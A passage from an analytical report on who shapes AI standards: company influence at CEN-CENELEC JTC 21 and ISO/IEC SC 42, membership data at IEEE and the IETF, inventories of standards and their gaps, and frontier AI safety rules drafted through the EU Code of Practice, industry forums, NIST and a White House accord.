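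The answers about working time might be even more useful, because company employees can be a minority of a committee and still do most of the drafting. If they are 38% of the experts but work ten hours a week on the standards while everyone else works five, they supply 55% of the hours.

### The push for ISO/IEC 42001

One dispute at JTC 21 is better evidence about influence than either headcount, because its outcome is public. Some participants wanted to use ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's management-system standard, to meet the quality management duty in Article 17 of the AI Act.

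An expert active in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that there was a big push for this "from the US, from Big Tech". A Microsoft employee who had edited the standard at SC 42 was also the editor for the item at JTC 21. Companies that already followed ISO/IEC 42001 would have had an obvious reason to support the idea, since they could have used one system in Europe and elsewhere.

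Opponents had two main objections. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair, said that ISO/IEC 42001 was about an organisation and its processes, whereas the AI Act was about products. A company could meet the standard and still sell a system that failed the Act's requirements.

The other objection was about the meaning of risk. The European Commission explained that ISO understood it as risk to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. If a recruitment tool wrongly rejects disabled applicants, for example, the risk to the company might be a lawsuit or lost customers, which it could weigh against the profit from selling the tool. Under the Act, the risk is the harm to the applicants, which the profit does not reduce. The expert who had worked in both committees said that nobody challenged ISO's definition at SC 42 until it came up at JTC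 21 in connection with the law.

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. The experts eventually agreed to go through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line, keep what fitted the Act and depart from it where necessary. The Commission assessed the international standard and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17.

ETUC reported that a draft of the replacement then received more than 1,100 comments. On 14 October 2025, Working Group 2, whose convenor comes from Small Business Standards, unanimously agreed on the text that became EN 18286.

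JTC 21 separately balloted a proposal to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 directly as a European standard. The proposal passed with 21 votes in favour, none against and five abstentions, and the enquiry opened in November 2025. As ETUC explained, ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover all of the Act's quality management requirements, so EN 18286 was to be the harmonised standard. Companies can use ISO/IEC 42001 in Europe, but it does not give them a presumption of conformity with Article 17.

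### Evidence for and against capture

If the expert's account is right, the story has some of the elements of capture. Companies that the Act regulates tried to get their preferred text accepted, and that text served the Act's purpose less well. The Commission's assessment independently supports the claim that the text served the Act less well. The evidence that companies tried to get it accepted comes mainly from one anonymous expert, though the Microsoft editor's role in both committees fits the account.

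But the attempt failed on the most important text, a separate one that has legal force. The working group approved the draft of that text without objection. If large technology companies controlled JTC 21, they should have been able to block the approval, or at least object to it.

This outcome may show that the Commission's veto works, rather than that the committee's experts were balanced. The Commission had made clear that it would not accept ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, so companies had little to gain by continuing to fight for it. The outcome is also not evidence about standards that nobody submits for citation in the Official Journal, because the Commission does not have to approve those. The same expert said that lobbying by technology companies had often limited SC 42's standards to recommendations, since requirements cost industry a lot of money.

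Companies could also have influenced the replacement, EN 18286. The experts started from ISO/IEC 42001, so some of its clauses probably survive in the new standard. That would be harmless where the clauses suit the Act. An analyst could compare the two published standards clause by clause to see what carried over and whether any of it weakens Article 17. This would reveal more about capture than a perfect list of employers.

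Some interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay itself, because they preferred to keep the work at the international level. The Commission's Joint Research Centre confirms that disagreements over new projects and their scope slowed the AI Act standards, but does not blame companies for those disagreements. At the November 2025 plenary, Commission representatives mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise. A company that believed in the international standard would have caused the same delay as one that was stalling, so the delay is weak evidence of motive.

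### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory first asked the Commission, in May 2025, for the experts' affiliations and the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. The Commission replied in August that it did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing who employed the experts. Yet five officials in its AI Office could log in to JTC 21's folders, and the Commission had written in January that minutes were uploaded to the same platform after each meeting. These officials could apparently read the minutes, even if the Commission did not consider itself to hold them.

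The campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025, before that reply arrived. They argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the Commission had to ensure the process behind them was open and democratic. They also said a few large companies dominated the work. They wanted the Commission to publish affiliations, minutes and working documents, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests.

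The complaint was more pressing because the standards involved fundamental rights. Gornet and Maxwell point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that harmonised standards had never before been used to show compliance with fundamental rights. Engineers who may be the right people to decide how to test the strength of a lift cable have no special authority over how much discrimination by a recruitment tool is acceptable.

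The European Commission answered that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise. Companies are also the main users of the standards, so it considered their central role reasonable. This is a good argument for having many company experts on the committee, but not for keeping their employers' names secret.

On accountability, the Commission pointed to its monitoring and review, the public enquiry, and the progress reports it receives from CEN and CENELEC every six months. After a standard is cited, member states and the European Parliament can object, and the Commission may restrict or withdraw the citation in response.

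These checks work less well when the law is vague. Article 9 of the Act, for example, requires providers to reduce risks until what remains is "acceptable". The Commission can reject a standard that lets a company trade people's rights against its profits, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001. But several readings of "acceptable", some stricter than others, might pass its review, and the experts who write the draft choose among them. The Commission says it is not allowed to interfere with the technical content once a standard meets the legal requirements.

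The Commission also opposed releasing the working documents, arguing that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished standards. This concern applies more to draft text than to a list of employers, which could not substitute for a standard.

In April 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that the Commission had clarified how it monitored the work and what it had done to include more groups. She still wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies, and asked for a meeting between her inquiry team and Commission staff.

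Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. The summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) gives three reasons. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it subjected standards to a meaningful review before approving them, and it was working to increase civil society's participation. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions.

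The decision concerns the Commission's conduct, because CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside the Ombudsman's remit. It clears the Commission of failing in its supervision but does not settle whether companies dominate JTC 21. The suggestions do not oblige CEN and CENELEC to publish anything, though legislators could require publication in the proposed new regulation on standardisation.

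## Membership lists and inventories at other AI standards bodies

Other AI standards bodies disclose more about their members than JTC 21 does. ISO and IEC report how many countries belong to SC 42, IEEE names the members of its AI committee, and IETF drafts usually show each author's employer. This information can help identify who is absent, but it cannot measure influence.

### Countries at SC 42

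Countries join SC 42 as participating members, which vote, or as observing members, which can follow the work and comment. SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, circulates a yearly plan with membership totals. The table compares JTC 1's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) with its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025).

| | September 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participating countries | 40 or 45 | 49 |
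| Observing countries | 25 | 26 |
| Experts | More than 800 | More than 800 |
| People at a plenary | About 250 | About 250 |
| Published documents | 32 | 40 |
| Active projects | 44 | 61 |

The 2024 plan gives the number of participating countries as 40 in one place and 45 in another. The later plan reports that membership grew by about 15%, which is true only if 40 was correct. If it was 45, membership grew by 7%. In either case, the reported numbers of experts and plenary attendees stayed the same. The new members may have sent few people, although a figure like "more than 800" is too imprecise to rule out some growth.

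A third of the 75 member countries, about 25, are developing countries. The plan does not define "developing" or show how many of the 25 can vote. Well over a hundred countries usually count as developing, so most of them are not members.

These totals do not show which regions are missing, but attendance at SC 42's parent committee gives some indication. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed 25 participating countries for its May 2026 plenary in São Paulo. Thirteen were European, six Asian, two African and two North American, and the others were Brazil and Australia. Peru attended as an observer. Nobody attended from Central America, the Caribbean, Central Asia or the EU's eastern member states. SC 42 has almost twice as many participating members, so countries from some of these regions may have a vote there.

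According to CEN-CENELEC's *Closing the Digital Standards Gap*, the World Bank's 2025 World Development Report describes a similar pattern in international digital standards, where low- and middle-income countries are under-represented, particularly in fast-moving fields.

### Who speaks for a country

The United States has one vote at SC 42, but dozens of organisations help decide how to use it. INCITS, an American standards organisation, runs the US mirror committee and listed 42 participants in April 2024. At least 25 were companies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia. Five were federal agencies and two were universities. The other ten included a trade association, a product-testing organisation and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity concerned with threats to humanity's survival. None was recognisably a consumer group or trade union.

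Several of the companies on the list have foreign owners. They include subsidiaries or laboratories of Nokia, Philips, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric, as well as Huawei's American research arm, Futurewei. A count by country would attribute the position they helped to shape to the United States alone. Counting officeholders by country has the same problem. The 2025 business plan lists the convenor David Filip only under Ireland, although Galvagna interviewed him as a Huawei employee.

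Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the American list. This supports what Roberts and Ziosi heard, that OpenAI and other developers of advanced AI were staying away from formal standards. But the list is more than two years old, and any of the four could have joined since.

Some people on national lists do little. The Bureau of Indian Standards' October 2024 *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* records whether each expert had answered a request to confirm their interest. Two of the first four experts listed for the working group on foundational standards had answered. The bureau marked the other two "No further response" and noted that one of them had left the organisation he was registered under. Four names are too few to estimate how many of SC 42's 800 experts are inactive, but the example shows why a count of registered experts can overstate the number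 doing the work.

Organisations that do not represent a country can take part as liaisons, which see documents and join discussions but have no vote. By June 2026, ISO listed 26 liaisons to SC 42 as a whole and three at working group level. They included Consumers International, ETUC, Small Business Standards and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. Some other ISO and IEC committees turned away ETUC and Small Business Standards. ANEC and ECOS, which represent consumers and the environment at JTC 21, were not on the list.

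### IEEE's AI committee

The roster on IEEE's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee* page gives members' affiliations but has no date. In June 2026 it had 82 members, and sorting them by the affiliation they gave produces these totals:

| Affiliation | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 26 | 32% |
| University | 26 | 32% |
| "Self" | 14 | 17% |
| Research institute or public body | 9 | 11% |
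| Non-profit organisation | 4 | 5% |
| Left blank | 3 | 4% |

This count puts consultancies with companies and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute with universities. Moving either would change the totals only slightly, but if the 17 people who wrote "Self" or nothing all worked for companies, the company share would rise from 32% to 52%. Some of them may be retired or self-employed, and others may have an employer that does not pay for their standards work, so the roster is not enough to tell whether companies have a majority. The two counts of JTC 21 differ on consultants for much the same reason.

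At least 12 of the 26 company members worked for Chinese companies. Alibaba had three people, more than any other organisation, and Huawei and Lenovo had two each. Nvidia was the only leading American AI company on the roster. The membership of the US mirror committee suggests that many American technology companies prefer to work through SC 42, so their absence from this committee need not mean that they take little interest in AI standards.

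The roster also covers only the IEEE committee responsible for a set of AI standards. Separate working groups write the standards and a ballot group votes on each one, so a company with nobody on the committee could still have an employee editing a draft.

### AI drafts at the IETF

Nobody seems to have published a count of affiliations for the new AI work at the IETF, W3C or ITU. That work includes the IETF's AI Preferences group, which is developing a way for website owners to state how AI systems may use their content. Outsiders could start such a count now at the IETF and W3C, but they would struggle at ITU, where most contributions are closed to them.

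IETF drafts are particularly easy to process because many are available in a machine-readable format. For example, the "organization" field in Yu (2026), *Network Trust Framework for AI Agents*, contains the author's employer, the China Internet Network Information Center. An analyst could download every draft from a working group, extract this field, merge variant spellings of each employer's name and apply the counting methods used for 3GPP. The analyst would have to open each draft because the summary in IETF's *Current Internet-Drafts* (2026) gives authors' names but not their employers.

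Missing employer data should be a smaller problem than in studies of email. In an April 2024 copy of IETF's *Internet-Draft and RFC statistics*, only 4.5% of authors had an unknown affiliation.

Deciding which drafts to include is harder. *Network Digital Twin and Agentic AI based Architecture* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, to help run a network. A search for "agent" would find both this draft and Yu's, but only Yu's is mainly about whether agents can be trusted. Wu's draft has six authors, of whom four work for network operators (China Mobile, China Unicom, Telefónica and Orange) and two are from Huawei and Daejeon University. Including it in a count of "AI agent" drafts would make operators look important even if they had no interest in safety rules.

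Both drafts are also individual proposals that no working group has adopted, and they are meant as informational documents, not standards. Most such proposals probably never advance, as in Simcoe and Waguespack's older data. A count of new drafts would show who wants to work on agents, but finding out who had persuaded a working group to take up their proposal would require a later count of adopted drafts.

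Huawei is one of the companies trying to start work early. On the IETF's project list for its 125th meeting, Huawei employees presented at least two projects on AI agents, one about agents' permissions and one about how they exchange context. The projects list four presenters, but one person presented both, so only three people were involved. At the next meeting, in July 2026, the slides for Huawei and China Telecom's *Agent Networking Infrastructure* (2026) called communication between agents an "urgent standardization requirement". If Büthe and Witte are right that the first stage of a standard is the most decisive, this early activity would be valuable. But a few examples cannot establish Huawei's share of the work, and the company has long been active in most areas of the IETF.

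Counts of drafts may soon become less informative because AI tools make drafts much easier to produce. Participants debated AI-written drafts in a February 2026 email thread, *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups*. Bob Hinden liked the idea of requiring authors to disclose that they had used AI to write a draft. John Levine expected the people whose drafts suffered most from AI writing to lie about using it. If Levine is right, analysts could not rely on disclosures to filter out those drafts and would do better to count drafts that a working group has adopted.

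### What an inventory of standards counts

Finding missing topics requires a list of what the bodies are working on. ITU leads the largest effort to build one across several bodies, the *AI Standards Exchange Database*, which has more than 870 entries. ITU set it up with ISO and IEC after the UN's Global Digital Compact called for better sharing of information about AI standards. It launched in July 2025 with just over 700 documents from ISO, IEC, ITU, IEEE and the IETF, according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*.

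The standards bodies submit the entries, and ITU planned to have a committee of their representatives oversee the content. Each body can therefore decide what counts as an AI standard. Entries include drafts, technical reports and guides as well as finished standards. The increase from 700 to 870 could reflect new work, but bodies may also have added older documents they had left out.

ITU does not give totals for each body, but other sources allow a rough estimate. IEEE (2025) said it had more than 100 standards in the database at launch, and SC 42 had 101 published documents and active projects two months later. If the database included everything from SC 42, IEEE and SC 42 would each account for about a seventh of the original entries. The remaining 500 would come from ITU, the IETF and other ISO and IEC committees. ITU probably supplies many of these, since Hennessy and Mügge found that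 it produces more AI standards than the other bodies.

That would not make ITU the most influential body, because an inventory gives every title the same weight. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements that auditors can certify a company against, while another SC 42 document, a technical report on "beneficial AI systems", only describes the benefits that AI can bring. At least five of the published titles that ISO lists under SC 42 are about big data, a subject the committee took over from another group in 2018. The database includes examples of how organisations use AI standards, but the fields ITU describes do not include how many organisations follow each one.

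The database sorts standards by industry, application and the human activity that the AI system automates, which should help a hospital find standards for medical AI. None of the categories ITU describes is a type of risk, so someone looking for standards on a particular danger, such as an AI system deceiving its operators, would have to search the titles and abstracts.

### Gaps named in the ASCET scan

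In March 2026, ASCET published a second inventory, a scan of AI standards intended to find gaps directly. ASCET is an American programme to support US participation in standards for emerging technologies, led by the standards body ASTM International and partly funded by NIST. The researchers combined public standards databases, government and industry strategy documents, and input from government, industry and academia (ASTM International, 2026). Their stated aim was to find priorities for advancing US leadership in AI.

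ANSI's *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (2026) highlights NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and SC 42's work as influential examples. It names three areas where standards are "lacking, insufficient, or fragmented": bias, the origin and history of data, and how people interact with AI and interpret its outputs. ANSI provides SC 42's secretariat and is a partner in ASCET, so it had a reason to draw attention to SC 42. Standards bodies also benefit when a survey finds gaps, because they can propose projects to fill them.

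SC 42 has existing or planned work in all three areas. It published a specification on bias in 2024, though this covers only systems that classify or predict numbers. It also has projects on teamwork between people and machines, and its data working group plans to address data provenance within three years. The scan seems to have identified weak coverage rather than a complete absence of work. This may be more useful to a standards body than a list of untouched topics, but it requires more judgement about how much coverage would be enough.

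Coverage may also be weak because the science is not ready. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a set of slides from March 2026, divides topics into three groups:

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Urgently needed and ready for standards | Terminology, testing methods and metrics, security and privacy |
| Needed, but requiring more scientific work | Energy use, certification and similar checks, test datasets |
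| Needed, but requiring significant foundational work | Interpretability, explainability, the design of human-AI interaction for decisions |

On this view, a shortage of standards on human-AI interaction is partly due to a shortage of research. A published document also does not prove that its topic was ready for standardization. An inventory would count explainability as covered because SC 42 published a specification on it in September 2025, but six months later NIST put the subject in its least mature group.

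NIST also helps to decide which topics get a standard. It contributes to 14 projects or series at SC 42, and in a pilot called Zero Drafts it writes an early text, collects comments and submits the result to a standards body. The pilot covers two of the four topics NIST first offered. Shrishak's point about companies that arrive with a ready-made text also applies to a government agency. NIST's slides also invite people to help "form coalitions to push back on ill-founded work". If such a coalition blocks a proposal before it becomes an approved project, an inventory will not list the topic, and readers may assume that nobody proposed it.

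### Standards for the most capable models

Several SC 42 projects could apply to the most capable models. NIST's slides list two documents on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and one on risks from generative AI. A NIST employee edits another project, which defines a common data format for reporting AI incidents.

A common format would make incident reports easier to compare, but it would not require anyone to file them. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed how prepared 24 countries were for the risks of advanced AI and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for sharing reports of incidents and near misses. A map that marked incident reporting as "covered" because SC 42 had a project on it would therefore leave out most of the problem.

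Qiao and colleagues also list the main catastrophic risks from these models: loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. This list can serve as a checklist for the inventories. The summaries of SC 42's published and new work in the two business plans do not mention deception, self-replication or dangerous capabilities. They do include two items related to loss of control, a published document on controllability and a project on human oversight.

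A standard's title is weak evidence of its content. A standard on red-teaming could include a test for deception without mentioning it in the title, and outsiders cannot read the working drafts to check. The three gaps that ANSI highlights include none of the four risks, but ASCET was looking for American priorities across all AI, and most AI systems are not capable enough to pose these risks.

SC 42's plans suggest that the committee is moving slowly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Its working group on computational approaches lists a "potential AGI related topic" among work for five or more years from now. If that work began in September 2030 and took 18 to 36 months, the range Roberts and Ziosi give for ISO standards, the first document would appear in 2032 or 2033. Other groups planned to address agents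 sooner, with the data group looking at data management for them within a year and the applications group identifying possible projects within three.

The missing topics may be related to who is absent from the committees. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have direct experience testing such models, appear on neither the 2024 list of US participants nor IEEE's roster. They may stay away because the committees spend little time on these risks, or the committees may do so because few members have the expertise. Both companies have also been able to work on safety rules outside the standards committees, where developers and governments have been writing them for these models.

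## Frontier AI safety rules written outside standards committees

OpenAI and Anthropic take part in several efforts outside formal standards bodies to write safety rules for the most capable models, often called frontier models. These include an EU code of practice, an industry forum, a US government centre and an accord with the White House. Countries don't vote on the texts, but these efforts could settle questions such as when a model needs extra safeguards long before SC 42 addresses them. A map of influence limited to formal standards bodies would make both companies look marginal.

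Outsiders can read three drafts of the EU code, but most of what they know about how the accord was drafted comes from anonymous sources.

### Drafting the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, but it largely serves as a standard because no harmonised standard covers these models.

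On 30 July 2024, the European Commission's AI Office invited people to take part. It also ran a public consultation, which drew almost 430 submissions, according to the Commission. From the independent experts who applied, the AI Office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups, and the Commission published their names. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text, and about 1,000 stakeholders could comment on it in meetings or, according to the Commission, in writing within two weeks.

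The Code of Practice had a tight drafting schedule. The European Commission announced the first draft on 14 November 2024 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024), and working groups met to discuss it the following week. The Commission reported that the chairs then received 354 written responses. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs wrote that they had concentrated on clarifications and essential details because time was short. Participants had until 15 January 2025 to comment on that draft and until 30 March to comment on the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

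The first draft drew 354 written responses, so at most about a third of the 1,000 stakeholders commented on it in writing. CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, put online the closing figures that participants later received: more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and more than 1,600 responses across the three drafts. If the two counts of responses are comparable, the second and third drafts together drew more than 1,200.

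An analyst can follow a commitment through three drafts and the final text, which is far more than JTC 21 allows. The submissions are harder to get. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". An analyst who traces text only from public submissions could therefore credit a change to a university that published its comments, even if a company had privately asked for the same thing. The chairs also made the final decision on wording, so even a complete set of submissions would leave their reasons unclear.

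The Commission and member states' representatives approved the Code in August 2025, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI were among the signatories that month. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

### Complaints about privileged access

Companies that provide general-purpose models could attend separate provider workshops as well as the working groups. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl argued, drawing on interviews and lobby papers, that the workshops and other forms of access had let large technology companies weaken the Code. They concluded that the companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" (quoted in Euronews, 2025).

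Others made similar complaints. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* objected to special access for a few leading US companies near the end of the process. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) called the procedure flawed and favourable to the AI industry. The council knew the process first-hand as a participant, but it also had a stake in the copyright rules.

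No one disputes that providers had separate access. When the third draft came out, the European Commission described each draft as reflecting views from both the working groups and the provider workshops. There is a reasonable case for such workshops, since developers know things about their models that nobody else does and have to carry out the Code's commitments. The Commission used much the same argument to defend the role of companies at JTC 21. But this argument better justifies asking companies for technical information than letting them argue for weaker commitments without other participants there to respond.

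It is harder to establish whether the access changed the Code. The public drafts make it easy to find a commitment that became weaker, but several parties may have wanted it weakened. For example, Euronews reported that the US Mission to the EU had also written to the Commission to oppose the Code. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that it did not get everything it wanted, though it may still have won some changes. The companies that signed may have been satisfied with the text, or may have found signing easier than proving their compliance another way.

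In June 2025, the two campaign groups took a related complaint to the European Ombudsman, alleging that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Euronews, 2025). They also said the Commission had not responded to them (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025). If the consultants helped sort comments or suggest wording, they could have had some of an editor's influence without being listed as chairs.

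### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that AI companies support. One of its aims is to identify best practices and support the development of standards. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) names a representative for each of the six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. At least three of the six work in policy or public affairs.

The Frontier Model Forum's current membership is less clear. Its undated home page, *Advancing frontier AI safety and security*, lists only Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. These four founded the Forum, so the page may show only the founders, or Amazon and Meta may have left.

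According to its *Membership* page, the Frontier Model Forum requires members to show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work and intend to contribute. These criteria rule out consumer groups, universities and nearly every company that uses AI without developing it. Outsiders can take part only as experts whom the Forum consults.

One such consultation led to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief based on discussions among member firms and outside biosafety experts. It describes an "emerging industry consensus" on when a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Readers can learn from that description which two groups took part, but not which company proposed the threshold or whether anyone wanted a lower one.

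A threshold like this could matter more than most clauses in a management standard. If it is set too high, a company could follow the rule and still release a model that gives dangerous help to someone making a biological weapon. The formal committees' published plans do not mention dangerous capabilities, so when a committee takes up the subject, the Forum's text may be the obvious starting point.

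### NIST and its Center

NIST's staff write its AI guidance, and anyone can comment on the drafts. Most of NIST's work on frontier models takes place in a unit that began as the US AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Since autumn 2026, the unit has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

On 24 November 2026, the Center asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives people to do a task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) uses "SI" (super intelligence) where most readers would expect "AI". The Forum's brief covers a similar subject, because a company needs some measure of uplift to know whether a model has crossed a biosafety threshold.

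Some companies can also reach the Center through testing agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the Center had agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It had also renegotiated its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Center's staff presumably learn a lot about testing from this work and have good reason to use it when writing guidance. But an analyst who compared the public comments with the final text would miss anything a company had told the Center during a test.

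Influence can also come from inside the government. According to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, officials at the Center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the Center's independence. This does not show that the White House has changed any technical guidance, but informal instructions would be even harder to trace than a company's private comments.

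### Government institutes as authors of standards

A government institute can contribute to standards by sending experts and draft texts to formal bodies, or by writing the rules itself. NIST does both, since its Center publishes its own guidance.

The case for giving such institutes a larger role is that their staff can test models before release, which few committee members can do. They can also publish a method without waiting two or three years for a committee to agree, and they have less reason than a developer to choose an easy test.

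The main objection is about legitimacy. Other countries can vote against a text at SC 42 but not against guidance from an American agency, even if companies follow it worldwide. A new administration can also change an institute's priorities, as the Center's successive names suggest. And an institute that tests models under voluntary agreements may hesitate to propose a rule that would make companies withdraw.

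Sending an institute's draft to a formal committee partly answers this objection, because countries can then amend or reject the draft. But the institute would still have the advantage of writing the first draft, and the committee might have too few members with experience of testing frontier models to challenge that draft effectively.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). The companies promised to adopt internal safety controls, hire an independent auditor and set up a board committee to review the results. The accord suggests that these steps might later become law. There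 is currently no mechanism to enforce them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

Meta seems to have had much more influence on the text than the other five companies that signed, though the list of signatories doesn't show this. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces the idea to a conversation that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had at a state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the meeting at which the executives agreed to it. Politico's sources called him the chief architect, though two of them said Nvidia's Jensen Huang and government officials had also helped shape the text.

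These accounts rely on anonymous sources, three at Semafor and five at Politico, and some may be the same people, but the two outlets agree on the main point. The accord went from idea to signing in little more than a week, which left no realistic opportunity for public comment. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting, but their companies did not sign.

The accord had no timetable until December, when the companies agreed dates with a White House task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the deadlines:

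| Commitment by each company | Due by |
|---|---|
| A team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public roadmap for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A board committee meeting on compliance (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

The fourth commitment could produce six different standards, because each company seems free to write its own. The roadmap is the only item on the list that the companies have promised to announce. An auditor could confirm that a company meets its internal standard, but if outsiders cannot read it, they won't know how demanding it is.

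### A planned self-regulator

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a more formal body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed the joint effort on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

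Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes a planned body that would set standards for testing AI models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. It is modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The comparison slightly overstates the new body's accountability, because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and can reject its rules.

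The three companies had originally wanted federal involvement. Stan attributes the failure of that plan to a lack of support inside the administration. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report, says the plan stalled because Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. Both explanations could be true, since their opposition may have led the administration to withhold support. If so, the two men helped to block one set of rules and then, within weeks or months, helped to write a milder one. Comparing the accord's drafts would not reveal their role in blocking the earlier rules, which may have been their larger effect.

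According to the same summary, Meta and many developers of open models would probably escape the new body's first round of assessments. Some people in the industry also fear that the body could shut competitors out of standard-setting. Its founders would decide which models count as "frontier", and that definition could determine who bears the cost of the rules.

Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the chair of the White House task force, Jay Clayton, may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that the success of such a body will depend on how it is designed. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulation but argues from the history of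 finance that it cannot replace public oversight.

### The same companies in several places

The table compares the Forum's members, the Code's signatories, the companies with testing agreements at NIST's Center and the signatories of the accord.

| Company | Forum (December 2025) | EU Code (August 2025) | Center's testing agreements (May 2026) | Accord (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
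| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | One chapter | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | No | No | Yes |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the three companies planning the new standards authority, appear in all four columns. None of them was on the April 2024 list of American participants in SC 42, while Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia were. The companies that seem most involved in AI safety rules therefore differ considerably between the formal committees and these newer venues.

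Some overlap is inevitable, because only a few companies develop frontier models and rules for those models have to involve them. The table is not evidence that the three companies coordinate their positions or get the rules they want. Companies that signed the Code accepted a text that independent experts wrote, but those that signed the accord may have helped to write it. Meta appears in only two columns, yet it has the best-documented influence on any of the four texts.

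The lists also leave out venues with a broader membership. The Open Secure AI Alliance, for example, had more than 120 members when it proposed its SAFE guidelines in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

All eight companies in the table are American. Huawei and Alibaba, which are active in the formal bodies, are absent, as are the businesses and members of the public who use the models. People outside the industry could comment on the EU Code and can still comment on NIST's drafts, but they could not comment on the accord.

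## How to map influence across AI standards bodies

A map of influence has to cover both the formal standards bodies and the newer venues, or it will badly underestimate companies such as OpenAI or Huawei that are mostly active in one group or the other. Each body keeps records differently, and some keep theirs secret, but analysts could build part of the map now.

### From a safety topic to a map

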